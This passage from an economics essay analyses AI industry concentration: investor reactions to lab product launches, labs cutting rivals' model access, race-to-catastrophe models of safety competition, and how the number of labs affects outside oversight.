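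Investors reacted to the plug-ins the following week. Kahn's *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (2026) put the loss in market value at $285 billion in 24 hours. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* reported that Thomson Reuters, which owns a legal database, lost about 15 percent of its value, the legal publisher RELX 14 percent and LegalZoom nearly 20 percent. On February 5, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could do financial analysis, and shares in financial services companies also fell, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). An index of software companies lost 25 percent between January 12 and February 23.

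A contract-reviewing plug-in could not have taken a noticeable share of Thomson Reuters' sales in a few days. Investors were selling because of what they thought Claude would do later, so the fall in its share price looks like an anticipation effect. But their beliefs need not have changed much. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a company loses 15 percent of its value if investors go from seeing no risk that a lab will displace it to seeing a 1.8 percent risk each year. Kahn argued that neither history nor economics supported the panic.

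Besides Anthropic's plug-ins, the rapid spread of OpenClaw helped trigger the February 3 fall, according to Tech Newsday's *Software shares drop as AI agents rattle investors* (2026). OpenClaw is an open-source agent that combines several models to book travel or draft emails. OpenAI also released a coding assistant on the same day as Anthropic's financial tool, according to Fortune (2026). An investor who sold because of OpenClaw was worried about software companies but did not necessarily expect a few labs to replace them.

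Event studies estimate the effect of news on share prices by measuring abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that its usual relationship with a benchmark does not explain. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this method to 31 American-listed companies around February 24, after Anthropic had promoted Claude as a way to modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. Over three trading days, the average abnormal return was −6.4 percent for eight companies that maintain or modernize COBOL systems and −2.6 percent for 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that rely on them.

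The first group's fall fits the idea that investors expected Claude to take their work. The second group's fall is odd, because cheaper modernization should help banks, but the benchmark may explain it. The study compares every company with seven software and infrastructure firms, including Salesforce and Adobe, whose shares had been falling for weeks. Software shares were beginning to recover around that date, and a rebound in the benchmark would make bank shares look weak even if they had barely moved. The study also focuses on February 24 partly because the groups differed most clearly that day, and choosing a date this way tends to exaggerate the effect. The paper describes its results as exploratory.

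*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It sorts companies by how strongly their share prices had moved with AI use in the previous 13 weeks. In the days around a release, the most positively exposed companies outperformed the least exposed. Investors therefore seem to revise their views of who will gain from AI when a model is released. But investors also learn from a release how good the model is, so the result does not isolate a reaction to expectations.

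Neither study can show whether the value that software companies lost moved to the labs, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. Nor can they measure the effect on startups, because startups have no daily share price. Startups' funding suggests the effect was mild. Goodman reported that Anthropic's legal plug-in attracted new investors to legal technology, and Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, was still among the best-funded application companies in the third quarter. In May, Andreessen Horowitz led a $10.5 million round for Stilta, a company founded that year whose agents look for conflicts between patents. Stock market investors were selling shares in established legal publishers while venture investors were backing the publishers' new competitors. This pattern is more consistent with a belief that AI will replace old software than with a belief that the labs will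 replace everyone.

### Who gets the models, and on what terms

Labs can also weaken a rival they supply by changing the terms of supply. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a coding tool that competed with Cursor, for $3 billion. In June, Anthropic ended Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Cuts Windsurf's Claude Access Following OpenAI Acquisition Reports*. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had been willing to pay for full capacity.

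Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf because OpenAI was planning to buy it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said that computing power was scarce and that Anthropic wanted to keep it for lasting partners. He also said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was moving toward a rival, as Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) recount in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and Cognition, another coding startup, bought the rest.

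OpenAI did something similar to Cursor after SpaceX bought the company. On August 28, 2026, it gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would not provide its next model, Astra. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated those terms. But OpenAI and Musk had also spent much of the year fighting in court, and Cursor now belonged to a competing model developer.

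Cursor was in a stronger position than Windsurf had been. Brandsit's *OpenAI cuts Cursor off from its models following its acquisition by SpaceX* reported that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5 percent of Cursor users' traffic, according to co-founder Michael Truell, and that Anthropic increased the computing power it devoted to Claude on Cursor. The market research firm IDC (2026) suggested that Anthropic's support might reflect the value of SpaceX's computing power. Anthropic had agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus One data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). StrictlyVC reported that Anthropic would pay about $1.25 billion a month through 2029. Because Anthropic depends on SpaceX for chips, it has a good reason not to cut off Cursor.

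OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on November 12. On December 2, it announced a new agreement that keeps its models, now including Astra, in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The agreement also adds protections covering how SpaceX can use the models and their output, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*.

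Anthropic and OpenAI had both supplied models to coding tools for months while selling competing products. Both reconsidered because a competing lab might come to own the tool. This makes buying a startup less valuable to a lab, because other labs may then withdraw their models from it. In *The Cursor Name Is Gone* (2026), Ehsan noted that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. A startup that wants to offer every lab's models therefore has a commercial reason to remain independent.

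Labs can also sell rivals a weaker model than their best one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, about a dozen by Besanson's count, because it was unusually good at hacking. The program, Project Glasswing, let them use the model to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic kept other paying customers on Claude Opus 4.7, so security startups outside the program had to compete with a weaker model. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards. Three days later, according to Madrona, a US government export order took both Fable and Mythos offline, so a startup can lose a model even when its supplier wants to sell it.

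OpenAI has also offered startups generous terms. In May 2026 Sam Altman offered every startup in the current class at Y Combinator, a program that funds and trains new companies, $2 million worth of OpenAI tokens in exchange for shares. The class had about 169 startups, so the offer was worth up to $338 million at OpenAI's prices. OpenAI's stake depends on each startup's valuation at its next major funding round. A startup valued at $40 million would give up about 5 percent, and one valued at $100 million about 2 percent.

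The tokens replace cash that a founder would otherwise have to raise, so the offer makes entry easier. But it also works like the "dominate" strategy in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, in which a lab charges little at first so that a customer learns its model well and stays. Engineers at a startup with free OpenAI tokens have little reason to build on Claude. OpenAI's shares in these startups give it only a weak reason to treat them well, because with a 5 percent stake it loses five cents for every dollar of value that its own products take from a startup.

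### When poorer service pays

Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier uses refusal, price or poorer service to weaken customers who also compete with it. Besanson models a lab that sells startups inference, the running of a trained model, and competes with them through its own app. The lab can give its own app faster or more reliable service than it gives the startups. This makes the startups' apps worse, so some of their users move to the lab's app. But it also drives some startups away, and the lab loses what they paid for access.

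The lab gives its rivals poorer service than its own app when

α · m · s_L · [(1 − s_L) + s] > p · ρ · η / q.

The left side is what the lab gains from customers who move to its app, and the right side is the access revenue it loses, both per unit of service quality.

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect of a higher value on the incentive to give poorer service |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an app's quality that depends on the model service | Stronger |
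| m | The lab's profit margin on its own app | Stronger |
| s_L | Market share of the lab's app | Stronger, up to about half the market |
| s | Market share of each rival | Stronger |
| p | Price of access | Weaker |
| ρ | Probability that a rival is active and buying access | Weaker |
| η | How readily rivals leave when service worsens | Weaker |
| q | Quality of service that rivals receive | Stronger |

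An η of 0.5 means that 10 percent worse service drives away about 5 percent of the rivals. In the last row, the right side grows as q falls, so the lab may slow its rivals down without ruining their service.

For example, suppose the lab's app has 40 percent of the market and each rival has 10 percent. Let α be 0.8, m 0.5, p 0.15, ρ 0.5 and η 0.1, and let q take the value the model implies.

| Case | Gain from customers won | Access revenue lost | Poorer service for rivals? |
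|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.112 | 0.095 | Yes |
| Margin on the lab's app falls to 0.4 | 0.090 | 0.093 | No |
| Model matters less to app quality (α = 0.5) | 0.070 | 0.092 | No |
| Rivals leave twice as readily (η = 0.2) | 0.112 | 0.131 | No |

Doubling the price of access has the same effect as the last row. A lab that earns most of its money by selling access is therefore safer to depend on than one that earns it from its own apps. Besanson estimates that Anthropic gets about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses and model access and 20 percent from its consumer app, while OpenAI gets 66 percent of its revenue from ChatGPT.

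In another version of the model, startups become locked in over time. The lab treats everyone equally while startups are choosing a supplier, then lets its service decline until they are barely better off staying than paying to switch. A founder who foresees this may never enter the market, even though the service she would get today is excellent.

The extension to restricted models adds two quantities. The tier gap, τ, is how far the generally available model falls short of the best one, as a fraction of the best one's ability. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who cannot use the best one. The lab's gain rises with each as long as the other is above zero. For Mythos, Besanson puts τ at 0.25 to 0.40 on cybersecurity tasks and κ at 0.95. Rivals can erode an advantage in speed by improving their own service, but an advantage from a withheld model lasts until the lab releases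 the model or another lab matches it. Fable 5's release two months after Mythos suggests that such an advantage can end quickly.

Besanson's model has a single supplier, whereas a startup in 2026 could choose among several. In the model, η covers both startups that switch suppliers and startups that close. The model also assumes that a lab loses money when a customer leaves. If computing power is scarce, as Anthropic said it was when it cut off Windsurf, the lab can sell the same capacity to someone else and lose almost nothing. A shortage therefore reduces the lab's losses from foreclosure and also provides an innocent explanation for it.

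The estimates for particular companies deserve little weight. Besanson puts the gap between the service a lab gives itself and the service it gives rivals at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model, the gap equals the left side of the condition minus the right, divided by a cost parameter that the paper sets to 1. With the paper's values for Google (α of 0.80, a margin of 0.40 and 20 rivals), the left side cannot exceed about 0.084 whatever Google's market share, so the condition cannot produce a gap of 0.27. Besanson calls the figures illustrative and notes that no public data systematically measure such gaps.

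Besanson proposes an audit to measure whether a lab gives its own product faster and more reliable service than it gives its customers. Testers would send identical requests through the lab's product and through its API, the interface outside developers use, at the same time of day for several months, and compare speed and error rates. They would have to allow for the effects of extra software in the lab's product. Without such an audit, outsiders can only guess. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had diverted computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and ordinary capacity shortages or changes in how people used the model could explain the complaints equally well.

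### Neutral access

Ramzanali and Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, want the law to prevent labs from favoring their own apps. Under their proposal, labs could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality of service, cut off a customer because it competes with them elsewhere, or use customers' data to copy those customers' products. They compare this to older rules that made railroads and telegraph and telephone companies serve everyone on equal terms. Congress or state legislatures could pass such a law. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already bans similar conduct by large platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

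The proposal would have forbidden Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf if competition with OpenAI was the reason. It would be harder to apply to OpenAI's decision about Cursor, because OpenAI said it did not trust SpaceX to keep its contracts, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was the real reason. A broad rule could also discourage labs from selling access at all, since a lab that had to supply every competitor on equal terms might keep its best model for its own apps.

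Besanson's alternative, called Neutral Inference, would apply to a lab only if other companies depend heavily on its models, it competes with them in several fields, there is evidence that it discriminates, and switching is expensive. The lab would have to provide equal service within a small tolerance, keep records of how its assistant chooses between its own tools and other companies', and offer fair terms. Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four conditions, but the evidence of discrimination is the calculated gap, which nobody has measured, so by this standard regulators should begin with audits.

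Labs also need to restrict some access for safety. A model that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. If unrestricted release would cause $10 billion of expected damage and a limited release would prevent 80 percent of it, the restriction is worth having unless it costs other users more than $8 billion. The restriction can also give the lab and its partners a commercial advantage, but that does not show that the safety reason is false.

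To separate the two, Besanson would require a lab to publish its reason for restricting a model, admit everyone with a comparable need, including competitors, and state the conditions for a wider release. Besanson thinks Project Glasswing met these requirements, partly because its partners included Google and Microsoft. But both are very large companies, and the second requirement would help a small security startup only if someone checked whether its need was comparable to theirs. The December agreement between OpenAI and SpaceX suggests that contract terms can sometimes address a safety concern without a cutoff, though OpenAI needed three months and a threat to reach it.

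Using models from several labs, known as multi-homing, limits the damage a single lab can do. Cursor could offer Claude and Grok while OpenAI prepared to leave, and programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Competitive pressure also led Microsoft to add a second lab's models to its assistant, Copilot, which had relied on OpenAI's. Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8 to 11.5 percent between July 2025 and January 2026, and by March Microsoft let business customers choose Claude as well.

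Madrona advises startups to make their models easy to swap, which works best when another lab's model is nearly as good for the job. Swapping worked less well for Windsurf, which lost direct access to models that many programmers preferred and had to promote Google's instead. Swapping also doesn't help a startup whose suppliers all sell competing products, as the main suppliers of every coding tool now do. But the startup would be left without a good option only if all the labs offered poor service at once, and each lab would still want the revenue that the others gave up.

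Defenders of the industry's partnerships argue that they mostly reflect an efficient division of labor. Large technology companies are good at supplying money and computing power, and smaller developers are good at inventing things. Because developers usually deal with several large companies, no single partner can easily shut them out. Anthropic, for example, buys computing power from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, all of which develop their own models. This argument is more persuasive for deals between cloud companies and labs than for deals between labs and startups. Anthropic can make three suppliers compete for its business because each wants a customer that spends billions, whereas Windsurf had less than five days to find a replacement for Claude.

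## What concentration does to competition on safety

A lab that delays a model for extra testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Having fewer rivals could reduce this pressure and make the industry safer. But people who expect a few labs to dominate also expect the winners to gain more, and a larger expected gain gives every remaining lab a stronger reason to hurry.

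### Fewer labs and a larger prize

A standard economic model of a contest can separate the two effects. Suppose N labs compete for a prize worth V, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of everything the labs spend on speed. A lab that spends x while its rivals together spend y wins with probability x/(x + y). One more dollar raises that probability by y/(x + y)², so the lab keeps spending until V·y/(x + y)² = 1. If all the labs spend the same amount, y is (N − 1)x, and the condition becomes

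x = V(N − 1)/N², so total spending is V(N − 1)/N.

| Labs | Prize | Spending per lab | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | V | 0.14V | 0.83V |
| 2 | V | 0.25V | 0.50V |
| 2 | 2V | 0.50V | 1.00V |

Going from six labs to two cuts total spending by 40 percent if the prize stays the same. If the prize doubles, total spending rises by 20 percent. Total spending is unchanged if the prize grows by two-thirds.

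V is the difference between what the winner and the loser get, so it can grow even if the market does not. Suppose two labs compete for a market worth $100 billion. If both expect the leader to get 60 percent and the runner-up 40, V is $20 billion and they spend $10 billion between them. If they expect a split of 90 to 10, V is $80 billion and they spend $40 billion. The expectation of dominance that keeps founders out of the market therefore also makes the labs already in it race harder.

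In the contest, however, each of the two labs spends more than each of the six did, even when the prize is the same. If danger depends on how fast the most advanced lab moves rather than on total industry spending, having fewer labs might not help. The contest leaves out disasters, so settling this requires models in which racing can cause one.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published as a journal article in 2016) presents one of the first such models. Several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works,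 where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each such win is worth se more than a rival's. But it also has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and then it bears ε more risk. The two balance when

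s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. The danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. Take μ = 1. Six teams with an enmity of 0.25 choose a safety level of 0.67, which leaves a 33 percent chance of disaster. If four of them drop out and enmity stays the same, the remaining two choose full safety. If the two come to believe that the winner takes everything, so that enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, higher than it was with six.

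Having more teams does not always raise the chance of disaster. The table shows that chance when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, which means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 9.7% | 21.9% |

When teams know just their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often in a crowded field. Frontier labs are closer to the second case because they can test one another's released models, though they know less about unreleased ones.

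Armstrong and colleagues let teams differ in skill but not in resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a larger part of its share to speed, so the industry moves faster and the risk of existential catastrophe, which they call "doom", rises.

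They also find that firms expect to gain from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect to lose on average. A firm that quits would still suffer the catastrophe if a rival caused it, so, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

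More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the danger when the number of firms is below the same critical number and increase it when the number is above. If this is right, the $217 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of 2026 could have made AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how many serious competitors they had. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and speed.

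### Putting numbers on a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each effect might matter. Its model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to improving its AI, while safety research gets a fixed 5 percent. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. A lab that reaches the end point earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but later labs can still win it.

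In the main example, three racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a rule that set the same research share for all three to maximize their joint profit, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

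Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because a lab bears only 1/N of the danger it adds but keeps the whole benefit of finishing sooner. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25 percent.

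The formula makes it possible to change the number of labs and the prize separately.

| Labs | Prize's share of final value | Value of a head start (κ) | Threshold for a month's delay | Computing power for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 4 | 43% | 7.5% | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| 3 | 25% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
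| 3 | 75% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 95% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 15% | 9.5% | over 75% | 79–81% |

The prize's share of the industry's final value falls as labs join because each lab keeps some value whoever wins. The last row applies Gan's formula to a new case, in which one of three labs disappears and a head start becomes twice as valuable. The two survivors race faster than the three did. A larger prize alone would not produce this result, because even if the prize made up all of the industry's final value, the threshold for two labs would be 8.0 percent, just below the original 8.3. A belief in dominance probably raises both π and κ, especially if people expect AI to speed up AI research, because an early leader would then be harder to catch.

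Gan also tested how much of the race is due to the prize. If arriving early did not improve a lab's odds of winning the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If labs still competed for the prize but each bore all the danger it created, the chance would fall to 33 percent. Averaged over the two orders of removing these forces, competition for the prize explains 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. The share is 44 percent in a version that starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

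The 18 months and the 75 percent in this scenario are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model can therefore show how labs' speed would respond to a change, but not how fast they really race. It may also make consolidation look better than it is, because it assumes that when a lab disappears, its chips do too. But when SpaceX absorbed xAI and Cursor, the chips and engineers went to a surviving competitor.

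In the model, if every lab published its research findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule without anyone enforcing it. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and publishing also helps foreign rivals. Still, a lab that publishes less to keep competitors out also increases what the remaining labs can win by getting ahead.

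### Whether two leaders could slow down together

A small number of labs might find it easier to agree to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down." Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes coordination hard.

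In one model, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and every advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither advances further than it would if its rival stood still. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. The same can happen if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. Trust should be easier with fewer firms. A lab that is 90 percent sure its only rival will stop would be just 59 percent sure that five such rivals would all stop, assuming they decide independently.

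A firm in this model weighs the percentage by which its profit would grow against the chance of losing everything. Doubling all profits changes neither, so optimism about AI as a whole does not make firms take more risk. They do take more risk if they expect a larger share of their profit to depend on being ahead. This distinction matters for the claim about dominance because many investors are optimistic about AI as a whole and also expect profits to depend more on being ahead.

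*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, and each firm can race at speed 1 or keep pace with safety knowledge. Danger appears only when the leading firm is ahead of what safety knowledge can handle. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Racing is stable when the danger is below (1 − g)α, and keeping pace is stable when it is above (1 − g)(α − β), so either can happen between the two thresholds.

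If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two limits are 1.0 and 0.5. At a danger of 0.9, keeping pace together is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its current profit, and racing together is worth 0.34. Each firm would rather that both keep pace, but will race if it expects the other to. At a danger of 1.2, racing would no longer be stable.

If the market becomes closer to winner-take-all, so that α is 3 and β is 2, two firms that advance together earn the same as before. But the upper limit rises to 1.5, so at a danger of 1.2 they can race again. This is the effect of a larger prize when the number of firms stays at two.

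Keeping pace is harder when firms can hide new models, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. With the original numbers and a constant danger of 0.9, keeping pace fails if firms can hide a new model for longer than a racing firm takes to raise its profit about 3.4-fold. Labs keep models internal for a time, and much of the evidence about Anthropic's faster research remains secret.

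Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it usually helps. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, so a firm that slows down can expect a response. This is more realistic for real labs, which release AI models every few months and can change plans in between.

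How close the labs are to each other also affects how safely they compete. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. In the model, the smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for pausing to be rational. The temptation to race is strongest when the two states are level, and a state with a clear lead may pause while the one behind keeps racing. Similarly, in a laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A single dominant lab might therefore become more careful while its nearest challenger becomes more reckless.

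### When competition makes AI safer

The race models leave out customers, who can reward a lab for being careful. A bank that uses AI to process loans loses money when the model makes mistakes, and it can switch labs if several sell similar models. Suppose a serious failure makes a fifth of a lab's customers want to leave. A lab with $47 billion in yearly revenue, as Anthropic had in May 2026, would lose $9.4 billion if they all had somewhere to go. If only a tenth of them could find a good substitute, it would lose $0.9 billion and have much less reason to prevent the failure. A lone leader would also have less reason to let customers inspect its test results.

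This pressure works best for harms that fall on the customer. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces give companies more reason to take care over small risks and product accidents, but too little reason to prevent catastrophic accidents that hurt people who never bought the product. A law firm will notice if a model invents a court case, but it is unlikely to notice that a lab guards its model's weights badly, and it would suffer little of the harm if criminals stole them.

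Having more to lose gives large firms a different reason to be careful. Trout lists "judgment-proofness" among the problems that weaken care. A company that cannot pay for all the damage it might cause will ignore part of it. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point, which makes it worth $500 million to society. A startup worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution saves it only $100 million, and it won't take it. A lab worth $900 billion would, provided the courts would hold it liable. Neither firm has enough at stake to take proper care against a disaster that costs trillions.

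Larger labs also have more reason to invest in safety research. Trout notes that firms invest too little in it because much of the benefit goes to their competitors. A lab with half the market captures roughly half of the benefit when its research makes customers trust AI more, whereas one of ten equal labs captures a tenth. An accident damages the whole industry's reputation, and a larger lab bears more of that damage.

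So concentration should weaken the pressure to make reliable products while strengthening a lab's reasons to avoid a disaster that would hurt everyone. When the risk is such a disaster, Gan's formula implies that a lab with no rivals would choose the same pace as labs under the common rule. But a lab expects to have no rivals only if it is sure that nobody will catch up, and today's leaders are too close together for any of them to have much reason to think so.

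### What the labs have promised and done

Labs take their rivals' behavior into account in their own safety policies. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Kaplan, its co-founder, told Time magazine that it made little sense to be bound by such a promise while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

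OpenAI had taken a similar position earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it might relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It added that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would say publicly that it was relaxing the requirements.

These documents are good evidence of competitive pressure because the labs wrote them and named rivals as the reason. They are weaker evidence that having fewer labs would help. Anthropic's argument holds if even one rival is careless, so it would still apply in an industry of two labs. The exception for a clear leader suggests that the size of the lead matters more than the number of labs. A company may also use competition as an excuse to relax a rule it already wanted to relax, and outsiders cannot easily tell when this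 happens.

Later in 2026, Anthropic called for everyone to slow down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes its proposal for a global mechanism, which would need the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei published an essay in September in favor of "pacing the frontier", and that Sam Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and more than 1,300 computer scientists who signed an open letter soon expressed support.

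Executives give up little by voicing support, but the race models suggest that their support could be sincere. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues note that a firm may want an industry-wide rule because it would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A profit-seeking lab that wants to race if others race and slow down if they slow down would behave as these executives have.

Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for the others. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. No incident had prompted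 the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from research on more capable models to safety-related work.

A short delay is consistent with a race. A lab that has chosen its best speed loses very little by going slightly slower, because the gains and losses almost cancel near the best choice. If the delay postponed Anthropic's arrival by the full six weeks, its chance of winning the prize in Gan's model with three equal labs would fall from 33 to 31 percent. The decision shows that competition leaves a lab some room for caution, but a delay of six months would be much stronger evidence that a lab can resist the pressure. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to wait,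 since it would lose its lead if its weights were stolen, and its business customers care about security.

Most of the benefit of one lab's restraint depends on what its rivals do. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues expect competitors to slow down when a firm makes a credible commitment. Gan is less optimistic, finding that if one of three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others cut the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

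A small group of leading labs is more likely to follow one member's restraint, provided the others can see it. In Gan's model, when one lab slows a little, its rivals slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, this is always true. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and with six, more than 24 times. The size of the prize matters because a rival whose odds of winning have just improved has more to lose in a disaster and gains proportionally less from improving them further.

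Labs cannot easily see how much a rival has slowed down. Anthropic announced its November delay in an essay by its chief executive, and a rival that wanted to match it would have to trust Anthropic's account of how much research had stopped. After an earlier, temporary slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and could not rely on ad hoc decisions.

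## What concentration does to outside oversight

A verifiable slowdown would require someone outside the labs to check it, whether governments, auditors or nonprofit testers. The number of labs affects how well any of them can do so.

### Watching a few labs

Inspecting labs takes skilled people, who are scarce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. At that rate, assessing six labs once each would take about three person-years, and assessing fifty would take 26. A small group of labs is also easier to bring to an agreement, since their chief executives can all meet together.

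Inspectors learn by comparing labs, and they have fewer comparisons to make when labs disappear. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR included other labs' models. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier benchmark scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Nobody would have noticed the discrepancy if there had been only one lab to study.

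Large firms also lobby harder. Suppose a proposed rule would cost the industry $1 billion a year. If the industry consisted of two equal labs, each would lose $500 million and could sensibly spend $20 million fighting the rule. With fifty equal labs, each would lose $20 million, and most would hope that another lab fought it. A concentrated industry is therefore more exposed to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

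A government may also hesitate to stop a company that the economy depends on. On September 29, 2026, President Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Spending on data centers had sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Still, Anthropic's importance did not protect it from the June export order that took Fable and Mythos offline.

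### The White House accord

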